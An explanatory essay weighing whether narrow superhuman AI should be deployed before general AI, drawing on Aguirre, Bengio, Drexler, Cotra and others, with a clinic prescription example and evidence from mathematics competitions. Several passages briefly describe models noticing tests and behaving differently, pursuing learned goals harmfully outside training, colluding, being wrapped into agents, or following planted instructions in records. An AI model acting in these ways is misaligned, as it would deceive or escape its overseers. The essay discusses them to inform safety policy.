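# Whether narrow superhuman AI should be deployed before general AI as a safety strategy

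## What it means to deploy narrow AI before general AI

Some AI safety researchers propose deploying narrow AI systems before general ones. They would let AI act on its own in one field at a time, such as driving or reading medical scans, and only where it has outperformed people. Systems that can do almost any task would not be deployed until someone could show they were safe. Critics answer that general ability does not divide up by field, or that governments and companies should slow general AI as a whole. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use words like "narrow" and "superhuman" to mean different things.

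### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system can do one task or a small family of tasks, such as driving or predicting the structures of proteins. A general system can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction. Its examples of narrow AI are systems that rank web search results, classify animal species or play chess. ChatGPT and Claude are general. Developers build products like these on foundation models, which are large general models that serve as a base for more specific applications.

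In *Keep the Future Human*, the physics professor Aguirre (2025) offers a second way to tell narrow from general AI, which is more useful for safety. It depends on whether developers can predict a system's scope and behaviour, even if they cannot predict its results. A top chess program will make moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. A general model can surprise its makers in its scope and behaviour as well as its results. GPT-4's developers, for example, trained it to generate text, and it picked up abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended.

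Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to predict how proteins interact, find binding sites for small molecules and design peptides. Both classifications are defensible, since the model can be adapted to several tasks but they all concern molecules, a far smaller range than a chatbot covers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer to drop the two-way split. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticised an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues for treating generality as either present or absent, and proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a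 system has mastered. Five levels probably describe the technology more accurately, but someone would still have to choose the level at which a rule starts to hold systems back.

### Autonomy and deployment

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt a scale that engineers already use for cars:

- **Level 0:** the system acts only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates.
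- **Level 1:** it carries out a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- **Level 2:** it carries out a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over at any time.
- **Level 3:** it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- **Level 4:** it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
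- **Level 5:** it does everything without oversight.

Supporters of narrow-first deployment would consider a system successful at roughly level 4, where it has full freedom within stated limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not think level 5 is a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are both reliably aligned with human intentions and significantly limited.

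Deployment means putting a system to real use, as distinct from training or testing it. The deployed system usually includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. Deployment also differs from release. A company can deploy a system to its own staff before anyone outside sees it, so a ban on public release would not prevent internal use. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) cannot recall them or control how other people deploy the model.

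### Autonomy, generality and capability

Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability at cognitive tasks, which the essay calls intelligence. Each property can be high or low, which gives eight combinations. The examples below are Aguirre's, except for the spell-checker.

| Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A spell-checker |
| High | Low | Low | A bot that bids in auctions |
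| Low | High | Low | A small language model |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program |
| High | High | Low | A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability |
| High | Low | High | A self-driving car |
| Low | High | High | An "oracle" that answers questions but takes no actions |
| High | High | High | Full artificial general intelligence (AGI) |

Aguirre considers systems in the bottom row the most dangerous, and knew of none as of March 2025. The rows are less separate than they look in a table. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and very capable system that couldn't easily be made autonomous.

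AlphaGo's row is a little odd because the system acted alone during a game, with nobody approving each move. It was still safe, because its moves affected only the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture this with a property separate from autonomy, called efficacy, which combines how strongly a system can affect its environment with how much that environment matters. They distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where a system affects the world only through people who read its output and act on it. On their scale from 0 to 5, comprehensive control of a simulation scores 3, as does a tightly constrained ability to act in the physical world, while comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 5. Two systems with the same autonomy can therefore require very different amounts of caution.

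### Three ways of being narrow

So far, "narrow" has described what a system can do. People also use the word for general models that have been restricted in various ways.

An AI system can be narrow because of its training. Developers train a chess program only on chess, so it has no other abilities unless they train it again.

Developers can also make a system narrow by restricting its tools. A tool-restricted agent is a general model that can act only through a fixed set of tools and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the profile of the same foundation model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools that developers attach. The model still has its unused abilities, but it has limited or no means of acting on them.

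Finally, a system can be narrow because a regulator or an owner authorises it only for certain uses. Medical regulators, for example, authorise a device for an intended use, and its maker may not claim that it does more. This kind of limit restricts what people may do with the system but does not by itself change the software.

A general model can be deployed for a narrow use. In an imaginary case similar to a real pilot in Utah, a clinic uses a general model only to renew prescriptions. The model has two tools, one that reads a patient's record and one that sends a renewal to a pharmacy. The regulator authorises renewals of a short list of drugs for long-term conditions.

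This system has broad training, and the same weights can write software or discuss virology. Further training on pharmacy records would probably make the model better at renewals, but would not necessarily remove its other abilities. The system's tools are narrow, though less so than they look. The tool that renews a blood-pressure pill may also be able to renew an opioid, in which case only the system's authorisation rules that out. If the renewal form has a free-text box for notes to the pharmacist, the system can send any text through it, which makes the pharmacist a mediated environment in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. If a technician then adds a web browser so that the model can look up drug interactions, the system's reach grows enormously even though its authorised use hasn't changed.

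The opposite mismatch is also possible. A small program trained only to predict whether a renewal is safe would be narrow by training, yet an insurer could use it to decide whose cover to cut. A limit on authorised use might prevent this where limits on training cannot.

A claim that an AI product is "narrow" is incomplete without specifying whether the limit is on the product's training, tools or authorised use. Narrow training limits what could happen if the other safeguards fail. Limits on tools work only as well as the software that enforces them, and an administrator can remove them in minutes. Limits on authorised use work only if somebody checks compliance.

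### Better than whom, and at what

Supporters of deploying narrow AI first usually want a system to be superhuman in its field before it acts on its own. But "superhuman" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which humans the system must outperform. Aguirre raises the same problem with the phrase "human-level AI", asking which humans and which abilities it refers to. People vary greatly in their ability at any given task, and an AI system can be far better than them at one task and worse at another.

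Researchers compare AI with different human benchmarks. The scheme by Morris and colleagues uses skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least their 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th, and a system at the next level the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms every human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses a "well-educated adult". The choice of benchmark affects how even famous systems are classified. Aguirre treats AI as already superhuman at Go, but the version of Morris and colleagues' table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places AlphaGo one level lower, at or above the 99th percentile.

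Most people could not do the prescription model's job safely, so the average member of the public is too low a standard to be useful. A competent pharmacist is the natural comparison, and an expert one is a much harder test. Most adults drive, so the average driver is a meaningful standard for Waymo's robotaxis, though not necessarily the right one.

A formal definition in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) makes the moving parts visible. Take a human player H and a set of games Γ. A general AI system is superhuman if:

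1. it outperforms H in at least one game in Γ;
2. H outperforms it in no game in Γ;
3. human experts judge its strategy to be no worse than average in every game in Γ.

The definition is about general systems, but we can apply it to a narrow one by shrinking Γ to a single game. The system then has to beat H at that game and play respectably in the experts' judgment. When Γ is large, losing at any one game disqualifies the system. "Superhuman at renewing prescriptions" is therefore much easier to check than "superhuman in general", which is a large part of the appeal of deploying AI one field at a time.

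It also matters who chooses H and Γ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to performance-based claims about AGI because the claimant picks the set of tasks and can expand or shrink it afterwards. The same objection applies to narrow systems. A company that is allowed to drop difficult patients from its test can make almost any renewal system look superhuman.

Whether a model counts as superhuman also depends on the measure. Suppose that pharmacists make ten harmful mistakes in every 10,000 prescription renewals, all of them mild, and that the model makes four, one of which kills the patient. The model is better than the pharmacists if we measure the average number of mistakes, but worse if we measure the worst case.

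Rare events are even harder to measure, because a short trial will usually contain none. If disasters occur independently with probability *p* per renewal, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the clinic would need roughly 300,000 renewals without a disaster. A trial of 5,000 could measure the average number of mistakes tolerably well, but it could not show that disasters are this rare.

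### Strict, licensing and preference versions

People who say that narrow AI should come first may be asking for any of three policies.

In the **strict version**, nobody builds or releases general autonomous systems until they can be shown to be safe. Aguirre's proposal to keep the "gates" closed to full AGI is an example. It would still allow weaker general systems, and general systems that cannot act alone, under licences whose requirements rise with capability. Aguirre also thinks that an expert virology system should probably face a higher tier of scrutiny, even if it is narrow and passive.

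The **licensing version** allows general models to exist but limits what they may do on their own. They gain authority one task at a time, based on evidence, through a "domain gate", a rule that lets a system act in a domain only after it has met the standard set for that domain.

In the **preference version**, the mildest, users and agencies choose a narrow tool whenever one will do the job. This needs no new law and doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

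Each version would treat the clinic's model differently. A strict regulator would judge the model by its capabilities and prohibit it if it could run as a general autonomous agent, even if the clinic used it only to renew prescriptions. A licensing regulator would test the system on renewals and, if it passed, let it work alone on the listed drugs but not diagnose anyone. Someone who holds only the preference version would ask the clinic whether a small program built for renewals could do the work instead. The strict version therefore relies on limiting what a model can do, while licensing relies on limiting its authorised uses, backed by tool restrictions.

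General-purpose AI is already in use, so none of these policies can literally put narrow AI first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted almost a billion users in February 2026, a number that has since passed a billion. The remaining decisions are mainly about how much more capable the next general models become and which jobs they may do without a person approving each step.

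## The case for narrow systems first

The argument for deploying narrow systems first has four premises:

1. People can lose control of an AI system only if it is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once.
2. Narrow systems, and AI tools more broadly, can provide most of what people want from AI.
3. Engineers can test a system much more thoroughly when its task has clear limits.
4. A society that waits can still build general systems later, but one that releases them too early may be unable to undo the damage.

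Aguirre comes closest to holding all four. Other writers hold some of them and use them to support different policies, from a twenty-year ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically every cognitive task) to a rule that police forces should use simple tools when those are adequate.

### Why the combination matters

Aguirre thinks that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and capability, and that software with the same combination could replace them wholesale. If a system lacks any one of the three, people keep some control over it.

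Self-driving cars are the clearest case. Even one that drove better than any human would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could only drive. It could still kill people, and a faulty update to a whole fleet could kill many. The first premise covers only loss of control, not accidents or the deliberate misuse of narrow tools.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make a similar argument from a different set of properties. They describe three "pillars of agency": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge plus the ability to learn and reason with it). They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. By their definition a chess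 program has a goal, since it favours winning over losing, but it can only move pieces and its knowledge is limited to chess.

Bengio and colleagues do not include generality among their pillars. They treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence, which developers can impose by training a system on a small dataset for one task, or by distilling a specialised model from a general one. This makes the argument for self-driving cars weaker than it first appears, because a driverless car has a modest amount of every pillar. It has a goal, some power to act on the world and a fair amount of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues claim only that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their limited abilities keep the risk small enough. They would also restrict each agent's actions to its own field.

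Bengio and colleagues would prefer to build a "Scientist AI" with broad rather than narrow knowledge. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, but have no goals and almost no freedom in what it outputs. One of its jobs would be to check the actions that narrow agents propose and block the harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues accept narrow agents but look for safety mainly in removing goals, so they are allies of the narrow-first position more than supporters of it.

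Nobody has yet seen a catastrophic loss of control, so this premise rests on reasoning about what such an event would require. The reasoning is convincing for chess programs and cars, but less helpful for a general assistant that works alone for an hour at a time and is better than most people at some things. Aguirre would prohibit systems that match or exceed top humans on all three properties and asks for enormous care with anything approaching that point, so a regulator would have to decide how close a system may come.

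### How much narrow tools could provide

In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on alternatives to AGI, Aguirre argues that "tool AI" could deliver almost everything people want. People have barely begun to use existing systems, and some of the most capable programs, such as those for speech recognition or scientific prediction, are fairly narrow. Society also already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so it can give them better tools instead of building replacements.

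Aguirre admits that this plan would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost." The reply is that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society. That is true, but to judge whether the delay is justified, we need to know how likely these outcomes are and how much the delay would reduce that likelihood.

A second difficulty is that Aguirre's tool AI includes much that is not narrow: highly capable oracles, general systems at roughly human level, and combinations of components that are general together. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes an equally broad claim in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Miotti wants to prevent superintelligence, but expects that even without it AI will automate most labour at current rates, and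 will transform education and work within five to ten years. Chatbots and office agents would presumably do much of that. The case that society can manage without superintelligence is therefore much stronger than the case that it can manage with narrow systems alone, for which neither writer offers an estimate.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a more ambitious answer, called Comprehensive AI Services. It treats each task that AI systems perform for people, such as translation or engineering design, as a service. Developing new services is also a service, which people can use to build a system when no existing one can do what they need. The whole collection can eventually perform any task, so it has general intelligence in a useful sense, although no single system needs to pursue broad goals of its own. Agents are only one kind of product that the collection can supply.

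Translation is Drexler's example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. Design is a harder case, because designing and planning look like what a dangerous agent would do. Drexler argues that design breaks down into subtasks that don't require an agent, and that human oversight adds value to the work rather than hindering it.

If this works, society gets the benefits of general AI without general agents, and gives up much less by waiting to build them. But only a service's task has to be limited in this model. Drexler thinks a translator, for example, may work better if it knows a great deal about the world, so its training may be very broad. The services model therefore suits the licensing version better than it suits anyone who wants to keep broadly trained models from existing. Drexler also thought that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value", but the leading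 companies have since put a great deal of effort into building general agents.

Aguirre and Drexler both acknowledge that tools can be dangerous. Today, somebody who wants a new chemical weapon has to persuade a team of chemists to help, and Aguirre worries that a capable tool could replace the team. Aguirre also expects scams by machines that impersonate people, large job losses, and content designed to be compulsive for one particular person. Drexler devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of AI services, including the risk that they could help someone build the dangerous agents his model is supposed to make unnecessary.

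Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage these risks is "a clear...maybe", which later becomes "probably", on the condition that tools stay about as powerful as the most advanced systems of March 2025. Frontier systems have since become more autonomous, general and capable, so the reassurance applies to a shrinking share of the AI that people use.

### Why limited tasks are easier to test

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give the most detailed account of why narrow systems are easier to test. They write about policing, where both narrow and general AI are available.

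Before developers can train a tool to compare two photographs of faces, they have to decide what counts as a right answer, which in this case means correctly identifying whether the photographs show the same person. They label thousands of examples and train the model to reduce the gap between its answers and the labels. They can then count its errors, both overall and separately for each ethnic group, sex or age band. If the tool does worse on one group, they can look for the reason in the training data. They can also change parts of the input to find out what drives the score. The officer who receives the score knows what the software contributed and what remains the officer's own decision. Relins and Birks point out that the developers do most of this safety work by building the tool, whether or not they think of it that way.

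Suppose the police ask a general model to summarise the file on a child who may be at risk. The summary could leave out the one visit that mattered even if every sentence in it is true. There is no single correct summary to compare it with, so a reviewer who wants to be sure has to read the whole file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can have the full time saving or meaningful human review, but not both.

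Relins and Birks recommend a rule of "technological parsimony". If a narrow tool can address a problem, and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available, an agency should prefer it. If not, the agency should record why. This turns the preference version of the strategy into a duty. Relins and Birks concede that often no suitable narrow tool will be available. In those cases, they say, police forces should not use general models operationally until researchers have worked out how to evaluate them for specific policing tasks.

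They also insist on classifying a system by its underlying model rather than its packaging. By this standard, the imaginary clinic's prescription system is general AI, no matter how few tools it has.

This argument conflates two advantages. The first is measurable accuracy, which the face-matching tool has because its answers have a fixed form. A general model can have this advantage too. If the clinic's model may answer only "renew" or "refer to a pharmacist", the clinic can count its mistakes just as it would for a small program. The second advantage comes from narrow training, and restricting a general model's answers does not provide it. A general model might follow a sentence in a patient's record that reads like an instruction, whereas a small classifier trained on renewals cannot follow instructions.

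Some of the safety that Relins and Birks attribute to narrow AI comes from its cost. Narrow tools need labelled data and specialist engineers, so they arrive slowly enough for regulators and auditors to keep up. That protection would disappear if general models made narrow tools cheap to build, as Drexler's development service is meant to do. Narrowness also hasn't guaranteed good results. Relins and Birks cite narrow AI's poor record in criminal justice, including facial recognition and tools that predict reoffending, though researchers could at least demonstrate the faults by counting errors.

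System safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazardous software for decades, supports a similar preference for different reasons. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on this discipline, particularly the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Software lacks the physical limits that steel places on a bridge builder, so developers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they tend to patch on another layer instead of redesigning the system. Eventually nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Engineers call this the "curse of flexibility", and Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe suggests building simpler models or using something other than AI.

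Dobbe's argument also counts against approving a narrow system on its test scores alone. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures, so a reliable component does not by itself make a system safe. A very accurate face-matching tool can do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, aircraft can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts, because pilots get live measurements and train for surprises. A narrow task therefore makes one part of the safety case much easier, but the rest still depends on who uses the system and how.

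Aguirre would require more than either of these works does. In Aguirre's view, any autonomous tool should come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. As of March 2025, Aguirre thought engineers could prove such things only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

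### What waiting is worth

The fourth premise is about timing. *Keep the Future Human* argues that if people wait until they can build general systems safely, almost everyone still gets the rewards, whereas if they rush, they could lose everything. The exceptions include people who die of a curable disease in the meantime. Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more powerful and independent systems one day, if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to.

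Other proposals specify how long the delay should last. *A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI published in 2024, would prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It starts with national laws, then adds international institutions so that rivalry doesn't cause the laws to collapse, and finally develops a science of intelligence that would let people build "transformative" AI under human control. Miotti says the 20-year figure is meant to make planners ask whether their measures would hold for that long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a delay that could also last decades.

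A simple calculation shows what such a delay has to achieve. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a catastrophe if general autonomous systems are deployed now, and *p*₁ the probability if people wait. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *B* the benefits that people forgo while they wait. Waiting pays if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B*.

*B*, the benefit lost by waiting for general AI, depends on how much narrow tools can do. If general AI would bring benefits of *G* a year, the wait lasts *T* years, and narrow tools supply a share *s* of those benefits, then *B* = (1 − *s*) × *G* × *T*.

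The following numbers are invented for illustration, except the starting risk of 10 per cent, which *An International Agreement* attributes to some leading experts. One unit is one year of benefits from general AI. In this example, the wait lasts ten years and narrow tools supply 80 per cent of those benefits, so *B* is 2 units. A catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units.

| Illustrative case | Risk without waiting | Risk with waiting | Expected loss avoided | Benefits forgone | Net value of waiting |
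|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting halves the risk | 10% | 5% | 50 | 2 | +48 |
| The same, but narrow tools supply nothing | 10% | 5% | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| The risk was tiny to begin with | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Others proceed anyway | 10% | 10% | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Others proceed and are more careless | 10% | 11% | −10 | 2 | −12 |

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. That threshold is low, which explains why people who take the risk seriously find the argument so persuasive. The benefits of narrow tools also matter less to the decision than one might expect, because in the first scenario waiting would still be well worth it even if the tools provided none.

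The result reverses if other developers carry on. A country or company that waits alone gives up benefits without gaining safety, and it may make matters worse if careless rivals take the lead. If the only possible outcomes are that everyone waits (the first row of the table) or that the others race ahead (the last row), waiting is worth trying only if the chance that everyone waits is above 20 per cent. If the others would proceed but be no more careless, 4 per cent is enough. This is why *A Narrow Path* devotes its whole second phase to international institutions, and why the argument depends so much on whether anyone could enforce the narrow-first order.

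The formula uses the reduction in risk, which can be small even when the starting risk is high. If general AI were 90 per cent likely to end in disaster whether it was deployed now or in ten years, waiting ten years would not make it safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. He will be right if researchers make progress on those problems during the delay and developers act on what they find. By the same reasoning, the delay should end when another decade would reduce the risk by too little to make up for what is lost by waiting.

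I would not lean too heavily on the 1,000 units, though.

If the loss from a catastrophe were a million units instead, the formula would justify a ten-year wait for a fall in risk of 0.0002 percentage points, which is too small to measure. Bengio and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with the precautionary principle, under which people should carefully evaluate a risk before taking it when the harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how long to wait or how much to give up.

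Waiting may also have disadvantages beyond delaying the benefits. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a short blog post, lists the four safety conditions in *A Narrow Path*: no AI may improve other AIs, none may be able to break out of its environment, none may be "unbounded", and developers must keep general intelligence below a superhuman level. The post objects that these conditions are fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. The ban on AI improving AI would also rule out a central part of Drexler's model, in which AI services automate AI research.

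### Whether narrow systems are good practice

Some people see narrow deployment as practice: regulators and engineers would learn from self-driving cars and systems that read medical scans, then apply the lessons to general systems. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) is the best-known proposal associated with this view, but it supports something rather different from deploying narrow systems first.

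Cotra wanted researchers to practise on existing models that were already better than some people at a particular task. The central example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which might have absorbed more medical knowledge than the average person but didn't reliably give the best health advice it could. The question was whether people who knew less about medicine than the model could train it to give that advice reliably. Superintelligence would pose a similar problem, but no human would know enough to check its answers. In 2021 researchers could still check GPT-3's answers, because doctors knew more than it did. Cotra called this arrangement "sandwiching" because the model sits between the non-experts who train it and the experts who judge the result.

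Sandwiching appeals to researchers because it lets them find out whether their methods work. However, if non-experts reward answers that look good, the model may learn to produce such answers even when they are wrong. Doctors can catch this in an experiment, but nobody could catch it in a model that knew more than every doctor. Cotra later argued that fairly naive training strategies could lead to an AI takeover, but remained fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

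A reader of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* objected that GPT-3 was a general model. If it was "narrowly superhuman" at medicine, it was probably just as superhuman at mechanics or chemistry, and a method that got good medical advice out of it would probably get good advice out of it on anything. AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program, really was narrow, but Cotra considered it a less interesting case. Go has a score, so nobody needs to judge whether a move is good. The practice Cotra had in mind needs general models, so a policy that held back all of them would prevent it. Aguirre's policy would not, because it allows weaker general models.

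Narrow deployment does teach some useful things. Regulators learn to investigate incidents, companies learn to report them, and both learn how to withdraw a faulty product. Other lessons probably won't carry over:

- **Honest tests.** A scan reader has no way of recognising that it is being tested. Developers of general models already have to worry that a model will notice a test and behave differently.
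- **Clear scores.** A car either crashes or doesn't. Much of what general systems produce has no agreed measure of success.
- **Goals.** Bengio and colleagues warn that a system can behave well throughout training and testing because it has learned a goal that happens to fit those conditions, then pursue that goal harmfully elsewhere. A narrow system has much less of an "elsewhere" in which this could show.
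- **Second chances.** An engineer can study a crash and fix the software. Loss of control over a very capable general system might be irreversible.

A decade of safe robotaxis would be good evidence about robotaxis and their regulators, but it would provide little evidence about whether a general agent had acceptable goals.

### Collusion and combination

A world of narrow systems would contain many of them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow AIs "could engage in collusion". Drexler is less worried, arguing in a discussion of superintelligent oracles that collusion is "fragile and easily disrupted", and that separate services let people set systems to compete with and check one another.

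Drexler's optimism is reasonable for systems that are narrow by training. To collude, two systems need a shared aim that conflicts with their users' wishes and some way of coordinating on it. A route planner and a scan reader have neither. This changes if both are copies of the same foundation model with different tools attached. They can communicate through any text field they share, and even without communicating they may make the same mistakes. If two inspection systems each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, both will miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but the full 10 per cent if they are copies that make identical mistakes.

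People can also combine narrow systems on purpose. Aguirre welcomes this and imagines general, highly capable systems built from parts that are nowhere near AGI, with people able to monitor what passes between the parts. But Bengio and colleagues describe how easily a safe component can become part of an agent. A user repeatedly asks their goalless Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some aim, has other software carry out the answers, and feeds the results back in. This loop has a goal and the means to pursue it, even though the component itself has not changed. Such a system would be dangerous by Aguirre's first premise once it was general, capable and autonomous enough. Its safety depends on keeping people involved, even when removing them would make it faster.

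Harm can arise without collusion or any plan to build an agent. The clinic might have two narrow programs, one that gives fewer appointments to patients whose prescriptions renew smoothly and another that renews prescriptions for patients with no recent complaints on record. Each passes its own test, but together they ensure that some patients are seldom seen, so their complaints never reach the record and their prescriptions keep renewing. As Dobbe points out, accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A regulator who approved the two programs separately would have no reason to notice the problem, and would need to test them again as a pair once the clinic connected them.

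## The case that general ability cannot be divided by domain

A narrow-first policy assumes that society can have excellent AI in one field without also having, or first building, AI that is good at most things. Critics doubt this for several reasons, though the evidence for them is uneven. Training on many subjects often makes a model better at each of them, and systems that choose their own actions and data tend to beat systems that only answer questions. Narrow services can become general once somebody connects them. Most jobs also contain exceptions that a specialist trained on routine cases can't handle.

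### Broad training and narrow tasks

Developers used to build a separate model for each task from labelled examples. Many now start from a foundation model, which has learned from a large and varied body of text, and fine-tune it, which means adapting it to a task with far fewer examples. This works because tasks overlap. A model that learns to predict the next word in contracts, chemistry papers and forum arguments picks up grammar, arithmetic and a good deal about how people behave, and a model that reads medical notes needs all of these. If a patient's note in the imaginary clinic reads "away till Lent, wants double supply", a general model has a decent chance of working out what the patient wants, even if no renewal record contained the phrase. A small classifier trained only on renewals would probably miss it.

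The benefit isn't guaranteed, because a model has limited capacity and learning some subjects helps little with others. Mathematics is a good test case because specialised and general systems were tested in the same competition a year apart.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six very hard problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the two specialised systems that the company tried on that year's problems. AlphaProof uses a language model and a search algorithm to find proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It then trains on the proofs that pass the check to prepare for harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. A year later the company used a version of its general model, Gemini, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe in *Advanced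 version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver standard) | 35 (gold standard) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by hand into formal language | The official wording |
| Time taken | From seconds to three days for a problem | Within the students' 4.5-hour limit |

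OpenAI's general model also solved five of the six problems in 2025. In an announcement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because the problems were different and a year of progress separated the systems. Luong and Lockhart also report that Gemini had extra training on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. AlphaProof was never purely narrow, since it started from a pre-trained language model and practised on about a million ordinary problems that a fine-tuned Gemini had translated into Lean. Both systems therefore combined general and specialised methods, but the 2025 Gemini entry was the more general of the two. It did better and didn't need the problems translated.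 By July 2026 the competition could no longer separate the best systems, since models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a better test than the Olympiad because nobody can train a model on solutions to an unsolved problem. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to an unreleased version of its general model, Claude. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof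 found with Claude.

The proof drew on an unusually wide range of mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach, adapting two ideas from a much simpler setting, but had little command of some of the advanced theory it required. Claude supplied that theory and proposed how long a certain chain of constructions should be, which was the decisive choice. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a link between unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

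This is good evidence that breadth within mathematics matters, but much weaker evidence that an AI that assists mathematicians also needs knowledge of virology or contract law. A model trained on all of mathematics and nothing else might have found the same proof, though it would still have needed ordinary language to follow Alpöge's suggestions.

Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to anything that people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI, in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both could be right, because there is no definite test of how well a wedding is planned. If Yudkowsky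 is right, though, that is a problem for supporters of narrow AI such as Relins and Birks, who prefer narrow tools partly because their tasks have answers that developers can score. General models would improve fastest at exactly those tasks.

Narrow software had its own success here, in checking the proof. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for a person to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of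 all 175,187 files, which found no errors. Proof checkers, which can only check proofs, let mathematicians rely on Claude's work without having to trust Claude, but few other fields have a comparable tool.

### Where specialised systems have led

General models have done less well in chess, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures. Chess programs such as Stockfish have played far better than any human for years. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models on Google's Kaggle platform in August 2025, but the games were full of elementary blunders. Google DeepMind's GenCast, trained on about four decades of weather records, beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97 per cent of the measures tested in a comparison published in 2024. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025. For protein structures, researchers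 use AlphaFold and similar programs, and a chatbot asked for a structure does best by running one of them.

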